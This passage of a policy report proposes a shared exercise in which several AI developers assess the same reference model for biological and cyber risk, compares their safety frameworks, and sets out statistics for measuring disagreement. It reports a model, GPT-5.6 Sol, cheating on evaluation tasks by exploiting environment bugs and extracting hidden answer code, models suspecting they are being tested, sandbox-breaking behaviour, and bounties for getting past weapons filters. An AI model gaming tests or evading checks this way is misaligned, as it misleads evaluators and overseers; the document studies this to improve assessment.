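| Google DeepMind tracked capability level (some risk areas) | Risk becomes significant but stays below the critical level | Starts a proportionate process of assessment and mitigation |
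| Google DeepMind critical capability level | Attackers cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Applies its most rigorous governance and mitigation |
| Meta "high risk" | Catastrophic outcomes that Meta identifies for each risk area | Adds safeguards to bring the remaining risk down to "moderate or lower" |

Google DeepMind added the tracked levels in April 2026, as *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post, explains.

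Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are the closest match, since both concern people with basic training and known weapons. But a model that helped a novice produce a small amount of a known toxin could reach High without reaching CB-1, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage. Neither company states how many novices the model has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, and Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is similarly ambiguous.

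CB-2 and Critical overlap less. A model that could run the entire production of a known biological agent by itself would be Critical under OpenAI's rules but would not reach CB-2, which covers only new weapons. OpenAI's rating of a model that let a team of recent PhDs develop a new agent would depend on whether its rules count recent PhDs as experts.

The baselines also differ. Anthropic's example baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so its attacker already has a capable chatbot, unlike the attackers in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines.

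OpenAI and Meta use "high" differently. OpenAI rates a model High based on what it can do, and the rating doesn't change when OpenAI adds safeguards, whereas safeguards can lower Meta's "high risk" rating. If both companies released equally capable models behind equally good filters, OpenAI could call its model High while Meta called its own "moderate or lower".

Developers also change their categories. Anthropic revised its definition of CB-2 in May 2026, so its verdicts from April and July may not be comparable. OpenAI has separate risk tiers for these weapons in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Participants would need to state which document and version they applied.

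A shared scale of general ability, even a perfect one, would not show how much a model helps a novice make a weapon. OpenAI has proposed basing common safety limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests, as the Greek technology site InfoCom reported in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. An organiser could instead ask every participant the same questions about the reference system, and ask which category their own company would assign it.

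### What a developer lacks when it did not train the model

Developers already run some of their tests on rivals' models. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, Meta lists biology scores for its own model next to those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On VCT, a virology test, Meta's model scored 51.9, GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 and Gemini scored 46.9. On another test, HPCT, Gemini came first with 64.3 and Meta's model scored 60.9. Claude Opus 4.6 has no score on any of the four chemical and biological tests in the table. Blocked questions can cause such gaps.

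Several other steps in a risk assessment are designed for a developer assessing a model it made. The table lists the main ones and the closest substitute for each when participants have only the weights.

| In-house evidence | Possible stand-in | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusal training | One version that the organiser has trained not to refuse, identical for everyone | Certainty that the extra training did no damage |
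| Checkpoints, meaning copies saved during training | Earlier public models from the same maker, such as Kimi K3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro | How and when an ability appeared |
| Private reasoning text | The model's full reasoning, which participants can read if they run the weights | Very little, for an open-weight model |
| Data on real use and misuse | Fixed figures for users and scale, and a red-teaming record for the filter | The behaviour of real attackers |
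| Comparison with the developer's previous model | The participant's own released models, run on the same tests | Knowledge of how the two models' training differed |
| Benefits of releasing the model | None; participants judge only the risk | The trade-off that a real release involves |

A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will fail a biology test even if it knows the answers, so developers want to test a version that doesn't refuse. Participants could remove the refusals themselves with a little further training, but doing this badly can damage the model's knowledge. A developer never has to do this to its own models, because it can keep a version from before refusal training. Differences in how well participants removed the refusals would therefore reflect the exercise more than their procedures. The organiser should instead supply a version without refusals, after checking that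 it does as well as the original on harmless biology questions. A participant that distrusts this version could make its own and report both results.

Missing checkpoints and training records hinder an assessment of a model's hidden aims more than an assessment of its biological weapons risk. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models and partly on how it trained the current ones. Nobody could make either argument about Kimi K3.1 Pro from its weights. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists four sources of evidence Anthropic uses to judge how its newest models will behave: monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and research into the models' inner workings.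 An outsider with the weights could attempt only the last two, and would have to start from scratch. For item 1, participants should be able to answer "cannot assess" on autonomous behaviour, and the organiser should not count that answer as a low or high rating.

Reasoning text is the one area where open weights give outsiders better access than usual. Participants can read all of it, whereas in 2025 Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. They can also check whether the model suspects it is being tested, a suspicion that Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced more often than other recent Claude models. A participant's automatic monitor may work less well on another company's model, so the participant's staff should check a sample of the monitor's decisions by hand.

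Evidence from use is much harder to replace. Anthropic learns from real misuse, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported in September that the company had stopped activity including research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to get past its biological-weapons filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported in October 2026 that it had compared an automated attack system with the results of five months of these bounties. The organiser could commission a similar bounty on the reference system's filter and share the results with every participant.

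A written specification also leaves out operational mistakes. Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons filters had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its February verdict (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In a shared exercise, the filter would work exactly as described, so participants that look hard for lapses in their own operations would have no chance to show it.

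Comparison with a previous model needs a special rule because it might end a developer's procedure early. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's overall conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) was that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Most frontier developers could probably reach the same conclusion about an open-weight model within days. The organiser should let them make the comparison, but ask them to mark where their ordinary procedure would have ended and then complete the remaining steps.

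Finally, a developer's procedure includes who makes the decision. At Anthropic, that is the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may be reluctant to spend time on another company's model. If junior staff decide instead, the exercise measures a different procedure. Participants should name the role of the person who made each decision, and the usual decision-maker should decide at least one item.

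### Running the exercise

This protocol is a proposal. It combines the order of the bank exercises with lessons from the joint tests, and its stages for planning and effort are inferred from the developers' policies.

The organiser first sends every participant the specification and collects questions about it. It sends each answer to everybody, because participants may have made different assumptions without noticing, for example about whether the free chat service keeps a record of past conversations.

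Participants then check that they are running the model correctly, much as the EBA has banks price their instruments before calculating risk. They all ask the model the same harmless questions, with the same prompts and settings. Easy questions work well because the model should get nearly all of them right, so each wrong answer probably indicates a fault, such as the parsing errors of 2024.

The organiser needs a rule for how large a gap to investigate. If a participant's score on *n* questions is *p*, its standard error is

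√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 1,000 questions and a score of 90%, the standard error of a participant's score is about 0.95 percentage points. The difference between two participants' scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 1.3 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of more than 1.96 × 1.3 ≈ 2.6 points only about one time in twenty. The organiser would investigate any larger gap. Since all participants answer the same questions, the actual chance variation should be smaller. The test should include a few tasks that require tools and a few very long answers, because short questions would not reveal a broken tool connection or a low token limit.

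Next, each participant registers a plan with the organiser before testing begins. Once a developer has seen its results, it can choose the tests that support a comfortable conclusion or interpret its threshold more loosely, perhaps without intending to. A registered plan makes such changes visible. Participants can still change the plan, since testers learn as they go, but they have to log each change with a reason.

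Some developers may find it difficult to register their procedure in advance. Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Such a developer could register what it does know: the threat scenarios, the kinds of evidence it expects to weigh, and an example of a result that would lead it to a different verdict. Registration may also make assessments tidier than they are in practice, which would make the participants look more alike than they are.

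Participants then carry out their assessments and submit by a common deadline, without seeing one another's answers. The organiser compares the submissions and tells each participant which of its entries are far from the rest. The organiser should not reveal the other answers or the median yet, because participants could then move towards the group without having found any mistake.

Participants check the listed entries and may resubmit, but only to fix plain errors: the wrong version of the model, a faulty parser, a misread specification or an arithmetic mistake. They must show the error in their logs. Doing more elicitation, choosing a different threshold or reconsidering a judgement does not count as a correction. A participant that changes its mind can file a new answer separately, and the organiser keeps all versions.

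The registered plan helps to settle borderline cases. Suppose a participant used the ordinary version of the model, which refused a third of the questions, and counted the refusals as failures. If the participant had planned to count them this way, the score reflects its method and should stand. If it had planned to use the version without refusals but loaded the wrong files by mistake, it should rerun the test.

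### What participants submit

| Stage | What the participant submits |
|---|---|
| Set-up check | Scores and raw answers on the shared test; software and settings |
| Plan | Threat scenarios, baseline, tests and scoring rules, thresholds with the policy's version, planned effort, role of the decision-maker |
| Test results | Scores with their margins of error, number of attempts, elicitation techniques, staff hours and computing cost |
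| Determination | Threshold call, required safeguards, remaining risk and confidence, on the common form and in the company's own categories |
| Correction | The changed entries, the cause of each error and the evidence for it |

Participants should submit their test results before their determination. Otherwise, staff who already know that the determination will be "low" might present the scores in a way that supports it.

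The common form has to separate questions that a single verdict combines. The example below shows how developers A and B might complete it for item 1, the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. All the figures are invented, and the novices attempt a harmless imitation task.

| Question | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A science graduate makes a known pathogen | A science graduate makes a known pathogen |
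| Novices who succeed without the model | 10% | 10% |
| Novices who succeed with the model, no filter | 14% | 35% |
| Elicitation effort | 300 staff hours | 1,200 staff hours |
| Threshold reached without safeguards? (yes, cannot rule out, no) | No | Yes |
| Attackers who get past the filter | 50% | 8% |
| Safeguards required | None | The filter as supplied |
| Remaining risk: extra successes per 100 attackers | 2 | 2 |
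| Acceptable to release as specified? | Yes | Yes |
| Confidence in the threshold call | 60% | 90% |

If *p*₀ is the share of novices who succeed without the model, *p*₁ the share who succeed with it, and *f* the share of attackers who get past the filter, the extra successes per 100 attackers are

100 × *f* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

This assumes that attackers whom the filter stops do as well as they would have without the model. The formula gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 2 for A and 100 × 0.08 × 0.25 = 2 for B. The two developers agree on the remaining risk and on the release, but A thinks the model is weak and the filter poor, while B thinks the model is dangerous and the filter good. Without the filter, as in item 2, A's estimate would rise to 4 and B's to 25.

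An organiser that saw only the final verdicts would record perfect agreement on item 1 and could not predict what each developer would do if someone found a way around the filter. Real assessments can also reach the same verdict despite disagreement about methods. According to thezvi's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low.

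The question about release refers to the system as specified because the verdict can depend on how the model is deployed. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the model's remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its own assistant. That conclusion would not automatically apply if the model's weights were released publicly.

The threshold question has three possible answers because developers do report "cannot rule out" as a finding. If the form offered only "yes" and "no", Meta would probably choose "yes" and another developer with the same evidence might choose "no". The confidence figure also needs an exact definition. It could be the probability the participant assigns to making the same call after twice as much testing. The organiser could compare that figure with what happens when a participant does the extra testing, although nobody can check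 it against real catastrophes.

Some fields will be hard to fill in. Google DeepMind assesses risk in terms of expected harm and may have no estimate of how many novices would succeed. Other developers may rely on expert red-teaming that yields a written opinion and no percentage. The form should accept a range or a short explanation, since a made-up number would look comparable when it isn't. A blank field can also be useful, because it shows which quantities a developer doesn't use in its decisions.

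### Fixing the effort or leaving it free

The organiser could give every participant the same effort budget, for example 300 staff hours and a set amount of computing, so that differences in the scores come from how well the participants use their time. But a fixed budget hides how much effort each developer considers sufficient, which is part of its procedure. It also favours some methods. By MCNAIR's account, Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 depends mostly on people questioning the model, so a tight limit on staff time would leave Anthropic with automated tests that normally play a smaller part. Staff hours are also not interchangeable, since an hour from an experienced virologist may reveal more than ten from a software engineer.

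If the organiser doesn't set a budget, each developer can work as it normally does, but the organiser can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor method or a short test. Companies may also spend less on a rival's model than on their own, since no product launch depends on the outcome. The organiser could check for this by asking each company to report its effort as a share of what it spent on its latest release, if the company is willing to disclose it.

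Suppose A stops after 300 hours with a score of 25, while B has a score of 28 at 300 hours and continues to 1,200 hours, reaching 45.

| Staff hours | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 28 | 3 |
| Each developer's own stopping point (300 and 1,200) | 25 | 45 | 20 |

A fixed budget of 300 hours would make the two procedures look nearly the same. With a free budget, the organiser would see a gap of 20 points and could easily blame A's testers for it, although they did almost as well as B's in the same time. The organiser would still not know whether A would have reached 45 with another 900 hours.

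Letting participants choose their own total but asking for interim scores at agreed points, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 hours, would preserve both kinds of information. For computing, participants can often work out the interim scores afterwards from logs, as the institutes did in the 2025 hacking tests when they recounted successes under smaller token limits. They can't do this for staff hours, so they would have to record scores as they go. This takes some time and might prompt a team to continue longer than it otherwise would.

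The deadline also limits effort. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it said the delay had led to better results. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Reporting only the total hours spent would not have revealed those omissions, so participants should also mark the techniques they used on a shared checklist.

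For the paper case, the budget only has to cover the time of the people who decide. The organiser should ask for that figure too, because a committee may reach a different verdict after two days of arguing over the same file than after two hours.

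## Measuring how far the verdicts differ

After the participants submit their forms, the organiser has to say how far apart the answers are. Some answers are numbers, such as the share of novices who succeed, and others are categories, such as "cannot rule out". Bank supervisors have measures for comparing numerical answers, but they designed these for several dozen participants, and an AI exercise would probably have between five and ten.

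### Spread among a handful of developers

The EBA uses two measures of dispersion. Its yearly figures rest on the first, which compares the 25th and 75th percentile answers (Q₁ and Q₃):

interquartile dispersion = |(Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁)|

coefficient of variation = |standard deviation / mean|.

Interquartile dispersion leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, so a few extreme ones barely affect it. The coefficient of variation uses every answer. The European Banking Authority (EBA) considers interquartile dispersion more robust when extreme values are common, but publishes both because together they help it find the worst cases. For one equity instrument in the 2025 exercise, it kept prices from nine banks. The middle half of the prices lay between about 288,000 and 291,000, while the highest was about 399,000. Interquartile dispersion was 1% and the coefficient of variation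 was 16%.

Ignoring extreme verdicts is reasonable when they are probably mistakes. But when AI developers assess the same model, a developer whose verdict is far from the rest may be the only one that found a dangerous ability.

Interquartile dispersion also cannot exceed 100%. If the 75th percentile answer is *r* times the 25th, the dispersion is (*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which is 33% when *r* is 2, 82% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 100. Estimates of rare catastrophes could easily differ by factors of ten or more, and the measure would then be close to 100% for nearly every item. It is better to take the base-10 logarithm of each estimate and report the differences, so that a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similarly coarse scale, with likelihoods estimated in bands such as orders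 of magnitude, because new and rare harms leave too little data for precise probabilities.

The spread also depends on the kind of question. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. One possible reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1. The organiser should therefore not treat a narrower spread on probabilities as proof that developers agree more about them.

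With few participants, chance has a large effect on any measure of spread. Laboratories face the same problem in small comparison tests. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, calculate how far the results of *N* laboratories can differ from those of the larger population they represent. In 95% of cases, the laboratories' average is within 1.96σ/√*N* of the population's average, where σ is the population's standard deviation. A second formula gives the range for the measured standard deviation. The table gives the results of both formulas as multiples of σ, assuming normally distributed answers.

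| Participants | The average can be off by up to | The measured standard deviation lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.35 and 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.55 and 1.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.74 and 1.26 |
| 43 | 0.30 | 0.79 and 1.21 |

With five developers, the measured spread could be almost five times as large in one round as in the next even if none of them changed their procedures, so a trend like the EBA's yearly figures would mean very little.

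Five to ten developers might be most of the companies that assess frontier models, and Kuselman and Fajgelj note that the formulas may need adjusting when the participants make up more than 5–10% of the population. If every such company took part, the organiser would know the spread for that round exactly, but one company joining or leaving could still change it a lot. Suppose five developers estimate that 10%, 12%, 14%, 20% and 40% of novices succeed with a model's help. If the developer that answered 40% withdraws, interquartile dispersion falls from 25% to 15% and the coefficient of variation from 64% to 31%. Programs also place the quartiles of a short list differently, and another common method gives an interquartile dispersion of 46% for the original five answers instead of 25%.

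The organiser should therefore list all the answers and treat any summary figure as secondary. A short list, however, makes it easier to guess who gave which answer. The EBA does not publish VaR results for correlation products, partly because so few banks submitted them that readers might identify the banks.

### Items with a known answer

Proficiency testing checks whether analytical laboratories get the right result. An organiser sends every laboratory a sample of the same material, such as water containing a certain amount of lead. Each laboratory analyses it by its usual method without knowing the correct result. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043 (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets requirements for the organisers' competence and impartiality, and ISO 13528 (ISO, 2022) covers the statistics.

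The organiser converts each result *x* into a score:

*z* = (*x* − assigned value) / allowed spread.

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the truth. The leaflet *Understanding PT performance assessment*, from Eurachem, a network of analytical laboratories, gives the usual limits. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable. In either direction, a score between 2 and 3 is a warning and one of 3 or more calls for action. If a laboratory's errors are normally distributed with a spread equal to the allowed spread, about one score in 20 will be beyond 2 and about three in 1,000 beyond 3.

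Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories*, recommend setting the allowed spread depending on how the results will be used. An uncertainty of 10% is probably good enough for many environmental measurements, but a buyer valuing a shipment of scrap that contains gold needs much more precision. An organiser that used the participants' actual spread instead would rate about 95% of them acceptable in every round, however poor their work.

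In an AI exercise, the models with planted traits come closest to this. Suppose the organiser has hidden an ability behind a password and knows that the model solves 80% of a set of harmless problems when given the password. With an allowed spread of 5 percentage points, a developer whose elicitation gets the model to 72% scores −1.6, and one that reaches only 60% scores −4. The 5-point spread is invented. Developers would have to agree on a real value beforehand, based on how large an underestimate could change a release decision. The limits of 2 and 3 would also be only approximate, because weak elicitation makes nearly all the errors underestimates.

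Thompson and colleagues do not let laboratories correct a result after submitting it, because the test is also meant to cover calculation and reporting. This conflicts with the rule proposed earlier that developers may fix plain errors. The organiser could score the first submission on items with known answers, and use the corrected submissions to measure how far the developers differ from one another.

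If nobody knows the true value, proficiency testers often use the participants' consensus, such as the median. Thompson and colleagues report that this works well in chemistry, but the consensus becomes too uncertain with fewer than about 15 participants. They want the ratio of the square of its uncertainty to the square of the allowed spread to be 0.1 or less. If the results of *n* participants have exactly the allowed spread, the ratio is 1/*n*, or 0.2 for five developers. If the five developers' results have twice the allowed spread, the ratio is 0.8, and they advise against giving any scores. Kuselman and Fajgelj also advise against using a simple consensus in small schemes.

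A consensus can also penalise the participant that is right. If four of five developers put too little effort into elicitation and the fifth finds the model's real ability, the fifth gets the worst score. The organiser should therefore give these scores only for items with a known answer.

### When the answers are categories

The simplest measure for categories is the share of developer pairs whose verdicts match. Four developers form six pairs, so if three of them say that a system does not reach a threshold and the fourth says that it does, three of the six pairs match, or 50%. The organiser should apply this measure to the common questions on the form, because the developers' own categories differ.

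Some answers match by chance, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two assessors, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed share of matches and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each assessor gave the same mix of answers at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two developers each make ten threshold decisions and each says "yes" once, but about different systems. They match on eight out of ten. The expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is (0.80 − 0.82)/0.18, or about −0.11. They agree 80% of the time, yet on the question of which system is dangerous they do not agree at all.

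"No", "cannot rule out" and "yes" also have an order, so a disagreement between "no" and "yes" is larger than one between "no" and "cannot rule out". Weighted kappa accounts for this. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level 96.7% of the time. Kappa was 0.58 when a one-level difference counted a third as much as the largest possible difference, and 0.73 when it counted a ninth as much. The organiser should choose the weights before seeing the answers, because the choice alone can make agreement look moderate or substantial. The assessors' disagreements were concentrated in cases where the evidence was a written description with no separate file to inspect. Paper cases consist entirely of written descriptions, so they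 may produce more disagreement than real systems.

For more than two participants, the organiser can average kappa over all pairs or use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic for any number of assessors. The organiser should calculate agreement separately for each question, because an overall figure does not show how much agreement varies between questions. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), three AI judges rated the risks in 1,200 answers from medical chatbots. Alpha was 0.48 for the overall risk score, but it was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four categories that had explicit wording to look for, such as dosages, and only 0.19 for high-risk medicines.

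A negative value is hard to interpret. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their alpha for how well the responses kept to appropriate boundaries was −0.20, which the paper attributes to differing principles about what AI should do. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a negative value of a related statistic for two experts, but notes that this can happen in small samples when the items differ little in quality. An exercise with six reference systems could produce a negative value for either reason, so the organiser should read the participants' explanations before drawing a conclusion.

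Participants can disagree about categories but still put the systems in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement on order:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of systems and *d* is the difference between the two ranks that a pair of developers gives a system. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026), four AI models rated Japanese companies' sustainability reporting from 1 to 5. On two of the three criteria, the average weighted kappa was only 0.36 and 0.30, but the rank correlations were 0.73 and 0.66. The models often agreed on which company was better while giving different ratings. The banks in the Basel Committee's study of low-default loans behaved in much the same way.

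### Separating level from order

An invented example shows how the organiser can separate the two kinds of disagreement. Four developers estimate the yearly probability that someone uses a reference system to carry out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The table gives the base-10 logarithms of their answers, so −5 means one in 100,000.

| Developer | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | Average |
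|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| B | −5 | −4 | −3 | −4 |
| C | −6 | −5 | −4 | −5 |
| D | −5 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| **Average** | −5.25 | −4 | −3.5 | −4.25 |

The organiser splits each answer into four parts:

answer = overall mean + system effect + developer effect + residual.

The overall mean is −4.25. A system's effect is its average minus the overall mean, which gives −1 for System 1, +0.25 for System 2 and +0.75 for System 3. A developer's effect is likewise its own average minus the overall mean. The residual is the developer's answer minus the sum of these three parts. For D's answer about System 2, the parts sum to −4.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = −3.75. D answered −3, so the residual is +0.75.

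| Developer | Developer effect | Residual, System 1 | Residual, System 2 | Residual, System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| B | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| C | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| D | +0.25 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

C's effect is 1 lower than the others', so C's risk estimate for every system is a tenth of A's and B's. C ranks the systems exactly as they do, with a rank correlation of 1. D has the same average as A and B, but considers System 2 more dangerous than System 3. Its rank correlation with each of the others is 0.5.

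A, B and C have small residuals because D's answers shift the averages for Systems 2 and 3. Without D, all the residuals would be zero. The organiser should repeat the calculation leaving out one developer at a time, to find which one causes the pattern.

A reader could correct for C's difference if the gap is the same for other models, as with the test scores in the first example of A and B. That correction doesn't work for D, because its difference from the others changes from model to model.

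Comparing only the verdicts could hide D's disagreement. If all four developers required stronger safeguards at a probability of one in 10,000 or more, A, B and D would require them for Systems 2 and 3, so D would appear to agree fully with A and B. C would require them only for System 3. If the threshold were one in 1,000, A and B would require them only for System 3, D only for System 2, and C for none.

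### How many systems the exercise needs

With only one reference system, the organiser could not have told C and D apart. On System 1, D gives the same answer as A and B. On System 3, C and D both give a tenth of A's and B's answer. On System 2, C's answer is a tenth of A's and B's while D's is ten times theirs, which suggests that D is simply more cautious.

Separating a developer's level from its residuals takes at least two systems. With only two, each developer's residuals are always equal and opposite, so the organiser cannot tell which system a developer sees differently. Three systems make this possible, but two developers ranking them in the same order would still be weak evidence of agreement, because random rankings of three systems match one time in six. Random rankings of four systems match one time in 24, and of five, one time in 120.

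Each risk area needs at least three systems, because a developer that gives low estimates for biological weapons may not do so for cyberattacks. In the sample set proposed earlier, a developer would give five answers about biological weapons (items 1, 2 and 4 and the two versions of the paper case) and four about cyberattacks (items 1 to 4).

Chance also contributes to the residuals. D's procedure may treat System 2 differently, or its testers may have had an unusually successful week. To distinguish these explanations, a second team at the same company could reassess one system without seeing the first team's work. This takes a lot of work for a full assessment but fairly little for a paper case.

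### When the uncertainty ranges are wide

Developers may be so unsure of their estimates that a tenfold difference does not amount to a contradiction. Suppose A's estimate for System 1 is −5 with a 90% range from −7 to −3, and C's is −6 with a range from −8 to −4. If the errors are normally distributed, each estimate has a standard uncertainty of 2/1.645 ≈ 1.22. Proficiency testers use the zeta score to compare a laboratory's result with an assigned value when both are uncertain. The same calculation for two developers is

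ζ = (*x*_A − *x*_C) / √(*u*_A² + *u*_C²) = 1 / √(1.22² + 1.22²) ≈ 0.58,

where *u* is each developer's standard uncertainty. This is far below the usual limit of 2. Each developer's range includes the other's best estimate, so neither has given a reason to think the other is wrong about the risk.

The difference between their procedures may still be real. A's range reflects A's uncertainty about the true risk, not how much its estimate would vary if it repeated the procedure. C's estimates are ten times lower than A's on all three systems, which would be unlikely if the procedures differed only by chance. The difference also affects decisions if both companies compare their best estimates with a threshold of one in 100,000, because A then requires safeguards for System 1 and C does not. If they compare the upper ends of their ranges instead, both require them.

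The organiser should ask each developer for a best estimate, a range and the figure it compares with its threshold. It should also report how wide the ranges are, because a range from one in a billion to one in ten will be consistent with almost every other developer's answer but is little help in deciding whether to release a model.

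## Tracing a disagreement to the step that caused it

Once the organiser knows how far the developers' answers differ, it can look for the step that caused the difference, because the common form records an answer at every step.

The organiser should check the steps in the order developers carry them out, because an early difference affects every later step. If A's software cuts off the model's answers, then A's score, threshold call and estimate of remaining risk will all be too low, and comparing thresholds would not reveal the cause.

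| Cause | Sign in the submissions | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or different set-up | Scores differ on the harmless set-up questions, or logs show crashes, cut-off answers or missing tools | Both developers rerun with the same software and settings |
| Different scoring rules | Developers count the same kind of run differently | Each developer scores the other's transcripts |
| Unequal elicitation | The lower score was still rising when the team stopped, or the teams used different techniques | The lower scorer repeats its tests with the other's prompts and tools |
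| Different threat scenarios | Developers imagine different attackers, but agree on any tasks they share | Both assess one agreed scenario |
| Different thresholds | Similar scores, different threshold calls | Everyone judges one set of scores |
| Different assumptions about safeguards | Answers agree without the filter and diverge with it | Everyone uses one measured rate of attackers who get past it |
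| Different tolerance for remaining risk | Similar estimates of remaining risk, different answers about release | Everyone judges one stated level of remaining risk |

### Set-up, scoring and elicitation

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for one model on the same benchmark, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

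The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the highest level to about 80 at the "low" level. Across effort levels, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Two testers who used different harnesses could therefore disagree about whether reasoning effort matters, even if both had good data.

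Readers who see only the scores can easily blame the model for such a gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol's score tripled when the company let the model retain its reasoning and condense long conversations.

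Neither harness is faulty. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The organiser of a shared exercise has to decide which of these it wants to measure. The invented specification for Kimi K3.1 Pro lists tools and a token limit but omits how the software handles long conversations, so it needs a line on how the version users would get does this. Participants who want to know what a determined attacker could achieve should still be free to build a better harness.

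Scoring rules can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By METR's definition, Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

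| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Sol's rank against other models also depends on the scoring rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

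METR's conclusion about risk did not depend on the choice. It judged that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI supplied those scores, so they are less independent than METR's own tests. The organiser should therefore trace verdicts as well as scores, because a large gap in one test result may not affect a verdict based on other evidence.

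The developers can easily confirm a scoring difference by rescoring existing transcripts, without running the model again. That difference may not fully explain the disagreement, though. METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks also influence how often a model cheats, so two developers could apply the same scoring rule and still get different results because one's instructions led to more cheating.

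Differences in elicitation usually take more work to trace. The interim scores and the checklist of techniques are the first places to look. The team with the lower score can then repeat some of its tests with the other team's prompts and tools. If its scores rise to match, the difference was in the techniques. If they don't, the other team may have had more skilled staff, or the two teams may have given the model different tasks.

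### Scenarios, thresholds, safeguards and tolerance

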